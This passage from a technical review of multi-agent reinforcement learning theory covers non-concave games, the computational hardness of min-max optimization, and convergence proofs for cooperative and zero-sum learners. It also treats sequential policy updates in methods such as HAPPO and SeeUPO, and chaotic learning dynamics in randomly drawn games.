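This problem can be avoided in some games. Suppose five agents stand in a row and each agent's actions affect only its neighbours. A coordination graph can then represent the joint Q-value as a sum of four tables, one for each neighbouring pair, with 400 entries in total. The sum is exact only if the true joint Q-value splits up this way. If the agents receive a reward only when all five act together, no sum of pairwise terms can represent the joint Q-value exactly, and the approximation error returns. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges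 that exact convergence guarantees are "generally unavailable" once neural networks compute the values. It relies on practical techniques for stability, including target networks and experience replay.

V-learning avoids the joint table in any game, but it runs a separate no-regret learner in every state. If there are too many states to give each its own learner, the learners have to share parameters, and the standard regret proof then needs a property that neural networks lack.

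### Rewards that are not concave

Both the classical proof that an equilibrium exists and the usual regret bound for gradient steps depend on each agent's reward being concave in its strategy. This means that a weighted average of two strategies always earns at least the same weighted average of their rewards. Mixed strategies in a table satisfy this, because an agent that plays halfway between two sets of probabilities earns exactly the average of the two rewards.

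Blending the weights of two neural networks has no such effect. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first unit's input and output weights are both 1, and the second's are both −1, so the network outputs x. Swapping the two units gives a different set of weights that also outputs x. Averaging the two sets makes every weight zero, so the resulting network outputs 0 for every input. If a task rewards outputs close to x, averaging two optimal networks can therefore produce one that performs poorly.

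Without concavity there may be no equilibrium. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example (x − y)², where one player chooses x between 0 and 1 to minimise the function and the other chooses y between 0 and 1 to maximise it. The first player always wants to match y, and the second then wants to move to the farther end of the interval, so at least one of them always wants to move.

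No pair of positions comes close to an equilibrium. The pursuer can gain (x − y)² by moving to y. The evader can raise its payoff to at least 1/4 by moving to the end farther from x, which is at least 1/2 away. The two gains therefore add up to at least 1/4, so one of the players can always gain at least 1/8.

Randomising solves the problem here. If the evader tosses a coin to choose between the two ends and the pursuer waits in the middle, neither can do better, and the expected squared distance is 1/4. But a policy network that outputs a single position cannot randomise. More generally, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) note in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* that mixed equilibria of non-concave games exist but may require randomising over infinitely many strategies. They take up Daskalakis's 2022 question of which solution concepts for such games are meaningful, always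 exist and are tractable.

| Solution concept | Always exists? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium in the parameters | No | NP-hard |
| Mixed Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium | Yes | NP-hard |
| Local Nash equilibrium | Yes | PPAD-hard |
| Stability against a finite list of changes | Yes | Efficient to approximate |
| Stability against small steps in a fixed direction | Yes | Efficient to approximate, up to a limited accuracy |

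(NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which most computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm exists.)

The efficient cases offer much weaker assurances. For example, a group of agents could learn until none would gain by switching to any of 1,000 saved networks. The number of rounds this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of networks, so a million networks would need about twice as many rounds. But if the guarantee must cover every setting of d parameters, the error falls as T^(−1/(d+2)) over T rounds. With ten parameters, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many rounds.

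If an agent can change its parameters only by a small distance, at most δ, ordinary gradient descent can limit its average gain from doing so to roughly δ². Cai and colleagues proved that guaranteeing a substantially lower limit for all changes of that size is NP-hard, even with a single player. Neither kind of stability rules out large gains from switching to a very different network.

*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) does prove that an approximate equilibrium exists in a large class of zero-sum games in which the players pick neural networks. Such games are not concave in the weights, but they can be concave in the functions the networks compute, and a large enough network can approximate a mixture of smaller ones. However, the theorem does not come with a training algorithm that converges, as *Exploiting hidden structures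 in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) points out.

### Gradient steps with nowhere to settle

Gradient learners may be unable to reach a game's equilibrium even when it is unique. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which several controllers act on the same system. The next state is a linear function of the current state and everyone's actions. Each controller's action is a linear function of the state, and each controller's cost is quadratic in the state and its own action. With one controller, policy gradient converges to the best policy, although the cost is not convex in the policy's parameters.

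Mazumdar and colleagues proved that, with several controllers, every point where all the gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium, so the learners cannot get stuck anywhere worse. But the equilibrium can be a saddle, which attracts the learners from some directions and repels them in others. In one of their examples, two controllers have two parameters each. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies a deviation by 1 − 0.05λ, where 0.05 is the step size and λ is 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 or −0.06, depending on which of four directions the deviation is in. Deviations shrink in the first two directions and grow in the other two. In the third, the factor is 1.0105, so a deviation doubles about every 66 steps. Learners who start at random near the equilibrium will almost surely move away from it, and smaller steps delay this but don't prevent it.

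The paper estimates how common such games are by fixing the costs and drawing 1,000 random systems for each of many settings. Between 0% and 25% of the systems had an equilibrium of this kind, depending on the setting. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because the paper reports at least 5% for every cost setting it tested with a parameter b equal to zero, but no cases when b ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 at costs that seem to fall within the same settings. The percentages are also weak evidence of how often such equilibria occur in games that people care about.

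In two of the games, simulated learners moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a cycle around it. Averaging their policies, which works in matching pennies, did not recover the equilibrium either. In zero-sum versions of these games, an equilibrium cannot be a saddle of this kind, and *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves that some policy gradient methods converge.

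The comparison with one controller shows that adding agents can remove a guarantee that held despite non-convexity. Non-convexity is not necessarily the cause of the loss, because gradient learners can also fail to reach the equilibrium of a general-sum game with a small table of rewards.

Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructed an example that defeats nearly any algorithm. Two players each control one number, x and y, and minimise their own losses. Close to the origin, the losses are approximately

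L₁ = −x²/2 + xy and L₂ = −y²/2 − xy.

Gradient steps of size η add η(x − y) to x and η(x + y) to y. At η = 0.01, the distance from the origin grows by about 1% per step. Far from the origin, other terms in the losses grow with the sixth power of x and y and push the players back. Both gradients vanish only at the origin, where either player could lower its loss by moving in any direction. An algorithm must therefore stop at the origin, stop where some player could still lower its loss, diverge or keep moving forever. A single learner does not face this problem, because a single loss function that rises in every direction always has a lowest point.

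Letcher showed that adding a good resting point to a game does not necessarily help, because the region from which an algorithm reaches it can be arbitrarily small. He also constructed a zero-sum game in which many existing methods, including extragradient, fail to converge at small learning rates. Extragradient, a repair for the multi-agent problem, does converge in zero-sum games where the players randomise over a table of actions, so it fails here because of non-convexity. However, these are specially constructed games with two parameters, and Letcher left open whether the same behaviour occurs in multi-agent reinforcement learning with large networks.

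### Small errors and different equilibria

Suppose a network estimates the rewards in the following game almost perfectly, and an analyst uses the estimates to predict what rational agents will do.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, T |
| **Player 1 defects** | T, −1 | 0, 0 |

If T = 1.01, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection and both get 0. If T = 0.99, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium and pays both players 1. An error of 0.02 in one number can therefore add or remove the equilibrium that a designer wants. In a game with returns of up to 100, that error is 0.02% of the scale, far smaller than the single-agent bounds allow.

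If a single agent making a one-shot choice estimates every action's value to within ε, the action that looks best earns at most 2ε less than the best one. With several agents, the same argument bounds exploitability, so at an equilibrium of the estimated game, each agent can gain at most 2ε in the true game by deviating alone. With T = 1.01, for instance, a player can gain only 0.01 by abandoning mutual cooperation. But this bound doesn't limit the difference between the predicted and actual rewards, which here can be 1. In zero-sum games, this difference is limited too, because the value of the game changes by at most ε.

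Nash-Q uses equilibrium rewards as targets, so the error also spreads through bootstrapping. At γ = 0.99, a change of 1 in this state's target can change a target ten steps earlier by about 0.9.

The new equilibrium may have less effect on agents that learn by gradient steps. With T = 0.99, a player gains from moving towards cooperation only if the other cooperates more than 99% of the time, so learners with random starting policies would usually end up defecting in both games. Small errors in estimating a game can therefore change its predicted equilibria more than they change what the agents learn.

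### When the harm is more than additive

The strongest proof that the two problems compound each other concerns a modest goal, finding a point where no player can improve much by a small step. A single learner can do this efficiently even if its loss is not convex. Suppose the loss lies between −1 and 1 and its slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. While the slope is steeper than 0.01, each gradient step with step size 1 lowers the loss by at least 0.00005. The slope must therefore fall to 0.01 or below within 40,000 steps, however many parameters there are.

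With two opposed players, one lowers the function while the other raises it, so the function no longer measures progress. If the function is convex in the minimiser's parameters and concave in the maximiser's, other efficient methods exist. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that without this structure, finding an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete. They also showed, without relying on any unproved assumption, that any algorithm that only evaluates the function and its gradient may need a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Their proof needed joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits the other's, but separate neural networks do not normally have these.

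*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when each player's allowed choices don't depend on what the other chooses. The proof encodes a circuit in the function being optimized. At any solution, either all the gates work correctly, which solves one hard problem, or some gate fails in a way that gives a solution to another. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

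| Finding an approximate stationary point | Convex, or convex-concave | Non-convex, or nonconvex-nonconcave |
|---|---|---|
| **One learner** | Efficient | Efficient |
| **Two opposed learners** | Efficient | PPAD-hard |

The problem is also tractable if only one player's side lacks the convenient shape. So, assuming PPAD problems have no efficient algorithm, the hardness comes from the combination. Bernasconi and Castiglioni make a similar point about the difficulties of adversarial training, which people often blame on non-convexity alone.

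A solution to this problem may still be poor. In the pursuit game, if the pursuer starts at 0.4 and the evader at 0.6, gradient steps move both to the right at the same speed until the evader reaches the end of the road. The pursuer then catches up, and both gradients vanish at (1, 1). The evader gets 0 there but could get 1 by jumping to the other end.

These hardness theorems concern worst cases, and nobody has shown that the games in which people train neural agents are among them. Hard cases also exist without neural networks. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-hard in some zero-sum games between two teams of two. Each player in these games picks from a finite list of actions, and teammates share a reward but choose separately. Optimizing the strategies of teammates who choose separately is a non-concave problem, much like training a neural network.

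Other tasks are already hard with only neural networks or only several agents. Finding the best parameters for a single non-concave objective is NP-hard. Nash equilibria of general-sum games and stationary coarse correlated equilibria of stochastic games are hard to find even with tables instead of neural networks. For these tasks, worst-case hardness gives no evidence that combining networks with several agents makes them harder.

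Results on how much data learning requires provide separate evidence. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster et al., 2023) studies learners that know only that the true environment belongs to a given class, a framework that covers general function approximation. For one agent, a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient gives upper and lower bounds on the data required. For several agents, the gap between the corresponding bounds is wider, and the paper proves that no reasonable measure of this kind can close it, even if one central program controls all the agents during learning.

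Foster and colleagues trace the difference to what the learner can observe. A single agent that tries a policy observes the reward it is meant to maximise. A program looking for an equilibrium has to minimise what the agents could gain by deviating, and playing the game does not directly reveal that gain. They show that the multi-agent problem is equivalent to a single-agent problem with hidden rewards. Their theorem establishes a gap in what such measures can predict, but it does not imply that several agents always need more data. In some classes of game, the multi-agent problem reduces to the single-agent one.

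Approximation error can also weaken a guarantee without removing it. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method used for poker, runs a no-regret learner at every decision point of a two-player zero-sum game. Garrido-Merchán notes that replacing the tables with a neural network adds a term to the regret bound that depends on the approximation error. More play cannot remove this term, so regret may not vanish, but if the network's error is small, the average policy is still close to an equilibrium.

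## What has been proved for several agents with function approximation

Despite the hardness results, theorists have proved convergence for several multi-agent algorithms that use function approximation. Each proof restricts the kind of game, the approximator or what counts as success, and these restrictions exclude most systems in which every agent trains a neural network. The theorems closest to commonly used algorithms concern cooperative agents that update their policies one at a time.

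### Cooperative agents on a network

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, studied agents that see only their own rewards but try to maximise the group's average reward. Each agent has a policy and a critic, a function that estimates Q-values. At every step, each agent updates its critic with its own reward, then averages the critic's weights with those of its neighbours. Suppose three agents are connected in a line, and their values for one weight are 0, 3 and 6. Under a standard averaging rule, these become 1, 3 and 5 after one exchange and 1.7, 3 and 4.3 after the next. The agents approach a shared critic for the average reward without revealing their own rewards.

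Zhang and colleagues proved that the critics converge with probability 1 and that the policies approach a stable resting point, which is close to a local optimum if the critics' approximation errors are small. The policies learn on a slower schedule than the critics, so each critic evaluates almost fixed policies, and the convergence argument for on-policy TD learning applies. The theorem gives no convergence rate and assumes that every agent sees the full state and all agents' actions.

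The policies here can be smooth neural networks, but the critics have to be linear. The paper notes that convergence with a nonlinear critic was unclear even for one agent, because TD learning can diverge.

### Nash equilibria in zero-sum games

A similar separation of speeds gives a stronger result for two opponents. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, each player observes only the state and its own actions and rewards. It keeps fast weights w, which estimate its Q-values against the current opponent, and slow weights θ, which determine its policy. At every step it makes the update

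θ ← θ + β(w − θ),

where β is much smaller than the learning rate for w. The policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q comes from θ and the temperature τ controls how random the policy is. With β = 1, the policy would follow w immediately, and the method would essentially be DQN with a softmax policy and no experience replay.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the Q-values are linear in the features, and that the features can exactly represent the result of a Bellman update for every pair of policies the players could use. They proved that the final policies then come within any chosen distance of a Nash equilibrium, measured by expected exploitability. The required number of samples is polynomial in the inverse of the permitted error, 1/(1 − γ), the number of actions and 1/λ, where λ measures how well the data determine the weights under the least exploratory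 pair of policies.

The dependence on λ can make this bound much weaker than it looks. One term in the bound is proportional to τ ln A/(1 − γ)², where A is the number of actions. With γ = 0.9 and ten actions, this is 230τ, so reducing it to 1 requires a temperature τ of about 0.0043. In the tabular case, if one action's estimated value is 1 below another's, a policy at this temperature takes the worse action with probability at most e^−230, or about 10^−100. λ can then be no larger than this probability, which makes a polynomial in 1/λ enormous. Features that generalise between actions may avoid this problem.

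### Coarse correlated equilibria in general games

In 2023, Qiwen Cui, Kaiqing Zhang and Simon Du, and separately Yuanhao Wang and colleagues, bounded the data needed to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in games with any number of agents and any rewards. Both results assume that each agent has its own features and that its Q-values, averaged over what the other agents do, are linear in those features whatever policies the others follow. The amount of data then grows polynomially with the number of agents and features, and does not depend on the number of joint actions. In Wang and colleagues' bound, halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data.

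Both groups address the problem of outdated data with policy replay, in which the agents store old joint policies instead of old transitions and run them again when they need data. Because the policies that produced each batch are known, the algorithm can estimate values under a fixed mixture of them. The agents must coordinate their replay during training, and they need shared randomness to carry out the final equilibrium. These results do not establish last-iterate convergence, as Chen and colleagues point out, and they do not cover neural networks, whose outputs are not linear in a fixed set of features.

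### Games with a hidden concave layer

In *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023), Iosif Sakos and colleagues allow nonlinear approximators if the rewards are concave in intermediate variables that the parameters control. In matching pennies, for instance, let a player's probability of heads be p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The reward is linear in p but not concave in θ. At p = 0.01, the slope of p with respect to θ is about 0.01. An ordinary gradient step on θ changes p by the square of this slope times the change from a direct step on p, so p moves about 10,000 times more slowly. The algorithm divides the gradient by the squared slope, so p moves as if the player adjusted it directly.

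If the rewards curve strongly enough in the hidden variables, the squared distance from the Nash equilibrium falls in proportion to 1/t with noisy gradients and exponentially without noise. Matching pennies lacks this curvature, so the guarantee there covers only averages.

Neural networks can qualify if the parameters can move the hidden variables in every direction throughout training. This is demanding for a policy, because one with 1,000 states and five actions has 4,000 free probabilities, and the correction involves a matrix with a row for each. The return from a task with several steps is also generally not concave in these probabilities. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it presses the correct button twice, and presses it with probability p each time. The expected reward is p², which is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, but 0.25 halfway between, where a concave function would be at least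 0.5.

### The climbing game

When all agents receive the same reward, a good algorithm should find the joint policy with the highest return. The climbing game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998, shows why an algorithm that is proved to converge to a Nash equilibrium may not find it. Each entry in the game's payoff table is the reward that both agents receive.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
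|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing at random, for an average reward of −3.4, and then take turns switching to their best response. Agent 1 switches to C, which raises the expected reward to 1.7, and agent 2 also switches to C, which raises it to 5. Agent 1 then switches to B, for a reward of 6, and agent 2 does the same, for a reward of 7. Every switch has improved the reward, but the agents are now stuck at a Nash equilibrium, even though they would get 11 if they both played A. If agent 2 mixes between A and B, A is agent 1's best response only when agent 2 plays A at least 73% of the time.

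### Updating one agent at a time

If both agents update at once, the reward can fall even when each update would raise it on its own. Suppose agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays C, for a reward of 0. Agent 1 could raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, and agent 2 could raise it to 11 by switching to A. If both switch, the reward falls to −30.

Heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO), which Jakub Grudzien Kuba and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids such conflicts by updating the agents one after another. Its theory depends on splitting the advantage of a joint action into a sum, in which each agent's term assumes that the earlier agents have already made their choices:

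A(a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(a₁, …, aₙ).

In the example, agent 1's switch to B adds 6 to the reward. After that switch, agent 2 would lower the reward by 36 if it moved to A and raise it by 1 if it moved to B. Agent 2 therefore chooses B, and the reward rises to 7.

Yifan Zhong and colleagues generalised this idea as heterogeneous-agent mirror learning. Each agent in turn maximises its own expected term minus a penalty for changing its policy. Leaving the policy unchanged scores zero, so the best update scores at least zero, and the sum over all agents cannot be negative. In a game with several states, the theory must also account for changes in which states the agents visit, as the single-agent trust-region guarantee does. The joint return then never falls. If the update order is random, the policies also converge to a Nash equilibrium.

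The order in which the agents move can determine which equilibrium they reach. In the example, if agent 2 moves first, it switches to A and the pair gets 11. If agent 1 moves first, they get 7 and stay there.

The theorem assumes that every agent knows its exact advantages and maximises its objective exactly. Implementations instead estimate the advantages from samples and take a few gradient steps on a neural network. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the theory also gives no rate of convergence for HAPPO.

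### A route to the global optimum

Zhao and colleagues proved that a version of multi-agent PPO converges to the best joint policy in cooperative games. This is consistent with the climbing game because each agent's policy can depend on the actions of agents earlier in the order. If agent 2 sees agent 1's action before choosing, it can learn to answer A with A, B with B and C with C. Agent 1 then gets 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, so it chooses A. In effect, the team becomes a single agent that picks its joint action one part at a time. Agents that must act simultaneously cannot use such policies directly, although agent 2 could predict agent 1's action if agent 1 never randomised.

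The policies are log-linear, which means that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. The critic can be a neural network, but only under the assumption that its error is bounded in every round. With N agents, A actions each and Q-value estimates no larger than B, the shortfall after K rounds is at most proportional to

[NB/(1 − γ)] √(ln A / K),

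plus terms for estimation errors. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the K rounds, not to the last one.

Suppose five agents have ten actions each, γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that B = 100. Without its unknown constant, the expression is about 76,000/√K. It falls below 100, the largest possible return, after about 580,000 rounds, and below 1 after nearly six billion. Errors in the critic add a term proportional to Nφξ/(1 − γ), where ξ is the typical error and φ measures coverage. More rounds cannot remove this term. Even with perfect coverage (φ = 1), an error of 0.01 adds about 5, again before constants.

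A second version of the algorithm uses pessimistic estimates, which err on the low side where the data provide little information. It needs good coverage only of what the best policy would do, but its estimation error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of samples. This version assumes that the Q-values are exactly linear and that the agents can try any joint action from states drawn from a fixed distribution. A stored data set is not enough, because the value of one agent's action depends on the current policies of later agents.

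### Turns of a conversation as agents

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of sequential updates to language models that complete tasks over several turns, for example by calling software tools. It treats each turn as a separate agent that sees the task and the earlier responses, and all the agents share the final reward. Training updates the agents in reverse order, from the last turn to the first.

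The climbing game shows why this order can help. Turn 1 chooses the row, and turn 2 sees that choice before choosing the column. Both start by choosing at random. If turn 2 updates first, it learns the best reply to each row, so turn 1 can then learn that A leads to a reward of 11. If turn 1 updates first, it switches to C, which has the highest average reward, 1.7. Turn 2 then gets data only on replies to C, and the pair may settle on a reward of 5. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because turn 2's untrained replies to A and B earn less on average. Hu and colleagues prove that updating from the last turn to the first converges to the best policy, provided that later turns are optimal when the earlier ones update.

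Their analysis of existing algorithms turns on how each estimates an advantage. PPO trains a critic, whereas group-relative methods sample several attempts at the same task and subtract the group's average reward. The paper gives the following conditions for convergence:

| Algorithm | Advantage estimate | Single turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | If the critic is exact | If the critic is exact |
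| GRPO | Group average, applied to each token | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| RLOO | Group average, applied to each response | If rewards are undiscounted | No guarantee |
| GSPO | Group average, applied to each response | If one normalisation step is removed | No guarantee |

A group average is a poor baseline for later turns because it measures every turn against the start of the task. Suppose a model succeeds half the time overall and 90% of the time after a good first turn. If its second turn lowers this to 80%, the true advantage of that turn is −0.1, but the group-relative estimate averages +0.3. In an ordinary policy gradient, this baseline error cancels on average because it is the same for every response the model could have given at that point. PPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so the error no longer cancels.

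The table's global guarantee for PPO assumes an exact critic, so it does not cover practical PPO, whose trained critic is never exact. The experimental results also did not follow the theoretical ranking. With Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, PPO solved an average of 39.4% of tasks on two tool-use benchmarks, while GRPO solved 42.4% and SeeUPO solved 60.8%.

SeeUPO's theory gives each turn its own policy, but its implementation uses one set of weights for all turns, so updating turn 1 also changes the replies just learned for turn 2. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and argue that a large model has enough capacity to behave differently at each turn. That capacity would allow the model to represent different policies, but it does not stop an update for one turn from altering another. The policies in the theory also depend only on the task and the model's earlier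 responses, which do not determine the situation if the software can respond unpredictably.

Two further comparisons help to separate the theorem from the performance:

| Version of SeeUPO | Average success |
|---|---|
| Reverse order, advantages normalised over the batch | 60.8% |
| First turn to last | 55.2% |
| Random order | 42.3% |
| Reverse order, no normalisation | 47.1% |
| Reverse order, advantages normalised within each group | 60.3% |

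Updating the turns in reverse order worked best, as the theory predicts, but updating them from first to last kept most of the improvement over GRPO. Normalising within each group lowered the score by only half a point, even though it breaks the guarantee. Removing normalisation preserves the guarantee but lowered the score by nearly 14 points. The paper reports one figure for each version, with no spread across seeds, so small differences are weak evidence. The large drop without normalisation suggests that numerical stability, which the convergence theorem does not cover, matters a great deal in practice.

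### Comparing a theorem with the system

Similar gaps occur in methods that combine the agents' Q-values. *Agent Q-Mix*, a method for coordinating language-model agents, has a convergence proof for Q-values stored in tables. The proof assumes that the method's formula can represent the true joint Q-values (realisability). In formulas of this type, the joint value never falls when one agent's own value rises, so each agent can choose its own best action.

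The climbing game violates this assumption. Agent 1 should rank A above B when agent 2 plays A, and B above A when agent 2 plays B, but a single set of values for agent 1 allows only one ranking. Linear mixing, which adds the agents' values, has the same limitation. If the agents try all nine joint actions equally often, the best-fitting sum assigns −9.2 to both playing A, where the actual reward is 11, and 8.8 to both playing C, where it is 5. Each agent then chooses C, and more data would not change this because the sum is already the best fit.

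A coordination graph with one table for the pair of agents would represent this game exactly, but it also generally loses its exact guarantee when a neural network replaces the table.

Before relying on a theorem of this kind to predict a system's behaviour, one can ask:

- **Can the approximator represent what the proof needs?** Some proofs require only the final Q-values to be representable, while others require the result of every Bellman update to be.
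- **What do the agents know when they act?** A policy that depends on a teammate's current action may be impossible to use when the agents act simultaneously.
- **Which policy does the result cover?** It may be the last one, a random one from training or a mixture that needs a shared signal. Developers usually deploy the last one or the one that scored best in tests.
- **How good is the limit?** In the climbing game, "converges to a Nash equilibrium" is true of both 7 and 11.
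- **Does the bound say anything at realistic settings?** Substituting the actual discount factor and number of agents often makes it vacuous.
- **Did the developers change the algorithm?** Shared weights, approximate maximisation and a few gradient steps per batch can each invalidate a step of the proof, even if the system performs well.

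## Cycles and chaos in the learning process

When no convergence theorem covers a system, researchers can still study the path that learning takes. They usually put all the agents' parameters into one list and treat training as a rule that turns each list into the next. A training run is then a path through a space with one dimension for every parameter. The path may approach a fixed point, where updates no longer change the parameters, or a limit cycle, a closed loop that it repeats endlessly. It may also stay on a strange attractor, a bounded region in which it never settles and never exactly repeats itself.

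### How chaos limits a forecast

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two paths that start almost together move apart. If the distance between them grows on average like e^(λh) over h updates, the exponent is λ. A negative exponent means small differences shrink toward zero. An exponent of zero is typical of a cycle, where a run that starts slightly ahead on the loop stays slightly ahead. A positive exponent on a bounded path is the usual sign of chaos.

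The distance doubles every 0.69/λ updates, so at λ = 0.01 it doubles every 69. If an analyst knows the current parameters to within a millionth, a forecast will stay accurate to within a tenth for about 1,150 updates. Measuring the parameters a thousand times more precisely adds only another 690. Long-range forecasts of the path are therefore infeasible even if the learning rule contains no randomness, although averages over the path may still be predictable.

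### Rock-paper-scissors

Many of these studies use replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. The probability x of an action changes at the rate x × (the action's payoff − the average payoff). For example, an action with a probability of 0.2 that earns 0.5 more than average gains probability at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. In matching pennies, players following these dynamics circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, as they do with infinitely small gradient steps.

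Learning can become chaotic when each player has three actions instead of two. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied versions of rock-paper-scissors in which one player gains a small amount ε from a tie and the other loses the same amount. The game is still zero-sum, and in equilibrium both players still choose each action a third of the time. Every path is regular when ε = 0, but when ε = 0.25, regular and chaotic paths are so closely interwoven that a small difference in the starting strategies can decide which kind the players follow. When the game is not zero-sum, Sato and colleagues found chaotic transients, which are periods of erratic movement that eventually give way to other behaviour.

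Chaotic learning lowers average rewards in some games but not in others. In the zero-sum game, according to *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, the strategies stay at a constant distance from equilibrium by a standard measure, and each player's average reward approaches the value of the game. The same paper also studies many agents with closely aligned interests who learn with fixed step sizes. Chaos leaves these agents persistently miscoordinated, and even their long-run average rewards are worse than at equilibrium.

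*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* shows that arbitrarily small noise can make replicator dynamics completely unpredictable even in matching pennies, where the players would otherwise follow regular cycles. Nothing pulls them back to the cycle they started on, so small disturbances can add up and carry them anywhere in the space of strategies.

### Randomly drawn games

To find out whether such behaviour is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew the payoffs of two-player games at random, with 50 actions per player. They varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs from −1, where the game is zero-sum, to 0, where the payoffs are unrelated. Each player keeps a score Q for every action and updates it by

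Q ← (1 − α)Q + expected payoff.

It then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). The parameter α is the rate of forgetting. At α = 0.01, a payoff from 69 rounds ago counts half as much as a new one.

The players generally converged to a fixed point when the game was close to zero-sum and their memories were short. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, they usually ended up in cycles or chaos. In the most complex example, the probability of an action could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rise suddenly. Some runs followed a complicated path for a long time before abruptly settling, so stopping them too early would have led to the wrong conclusion about their behavior.

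The chaotic attractors also differed in dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the path moves. Galla and Farmer point out that an observer can forecast a low-dimensional path by finding earlier moments that resemble the present and checking what happened next. If a match has to be within a tenth of the range in every direction, this takes on the order of 100 observations in two dimensions but 10²⁰ in 20. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos even with two actions per player, but only low-dimensional chaos. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some larger games are unlearnable, meaning that every learning algorithm would produce high-dimensional chaos. Their simulations cannot establish this because they used only one family of algorithms.

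Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the experiment to more players. A game with ten players and ten actions each needs 100 billion payoffs, so they simulated only two to five players, with between 50 and four actions, and ran each setting from 500 random starting points. For games with very many actions they used methods from statistical physics. With p players and unrelated payoffs, learning settles at a single fixed point only if

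α/β > √(e(p − 1)),

where e ≈ 2.718 and β is scaled to the size of the game. At β = 0.05, two players must give a payoff half its original weight within about eight rounds, and ten players within about two and a half.

Weak forgetting leads to chaos when the players' interests conflict, but to several fixed points when their interests coincide, and the starting strategies determine which one the players reach. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, since any amount of forgetting makes learning converge. In zero-sum games with three or more players, chaos persists over a range of forgetting rates.

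These results show that non-convergence is common in games with random payoffs under one learning rule. The games that people build or play have far more structure than independent random draws, so the frequencies do not carry over to them. The simulations also counted a run as chaotic if it had reached neither a fixed point nor a cycle after 500,000 steps, which would include very long transients. The simulations matched the theory least well for five players, who each had only four actions.

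### Games that imitate other systems

Knowing a game and its players' learning rule completely may not be enough to predict what the players will eventually do. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that replicator dynamics can approximate almost any smooth system. Given such a system, a time span and a permitted error, they can construct a payoff table that makes the players' strategies track the system within that error for the whole time span. The table may need many more actions than the system has variables.

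One example is the Lorenz system, a three-variable model that became the standard illustration of chaos. It fits exactly into a game with 11 actions. The players' strategies trace its butterfly-shaped attractor while their average regret goes to zero, so they meet the no-regret standard even though their behaviour never becomes regular.

The same researchers proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) that there is a game in which replicator dynamics can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. The starting strategies encode the program and its input, and the path enters a particular region if and only if the program halts with a particular output. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will halt, so no procedure can determine for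 every starting point in this game whether learning will ever enter a given region.

Andrade and colleagues conclude that whether learning converges to an equilibrium is undecidable in general, because this is a special case of asking whether a path reaches a region. That step needs more argument, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the regions in their proof represent the outputs of programs. They note that the question may be decidable for particular games and algorithms. The game in their proof has up to about 10¹⁷ actions, though they think this upper bound is loose.

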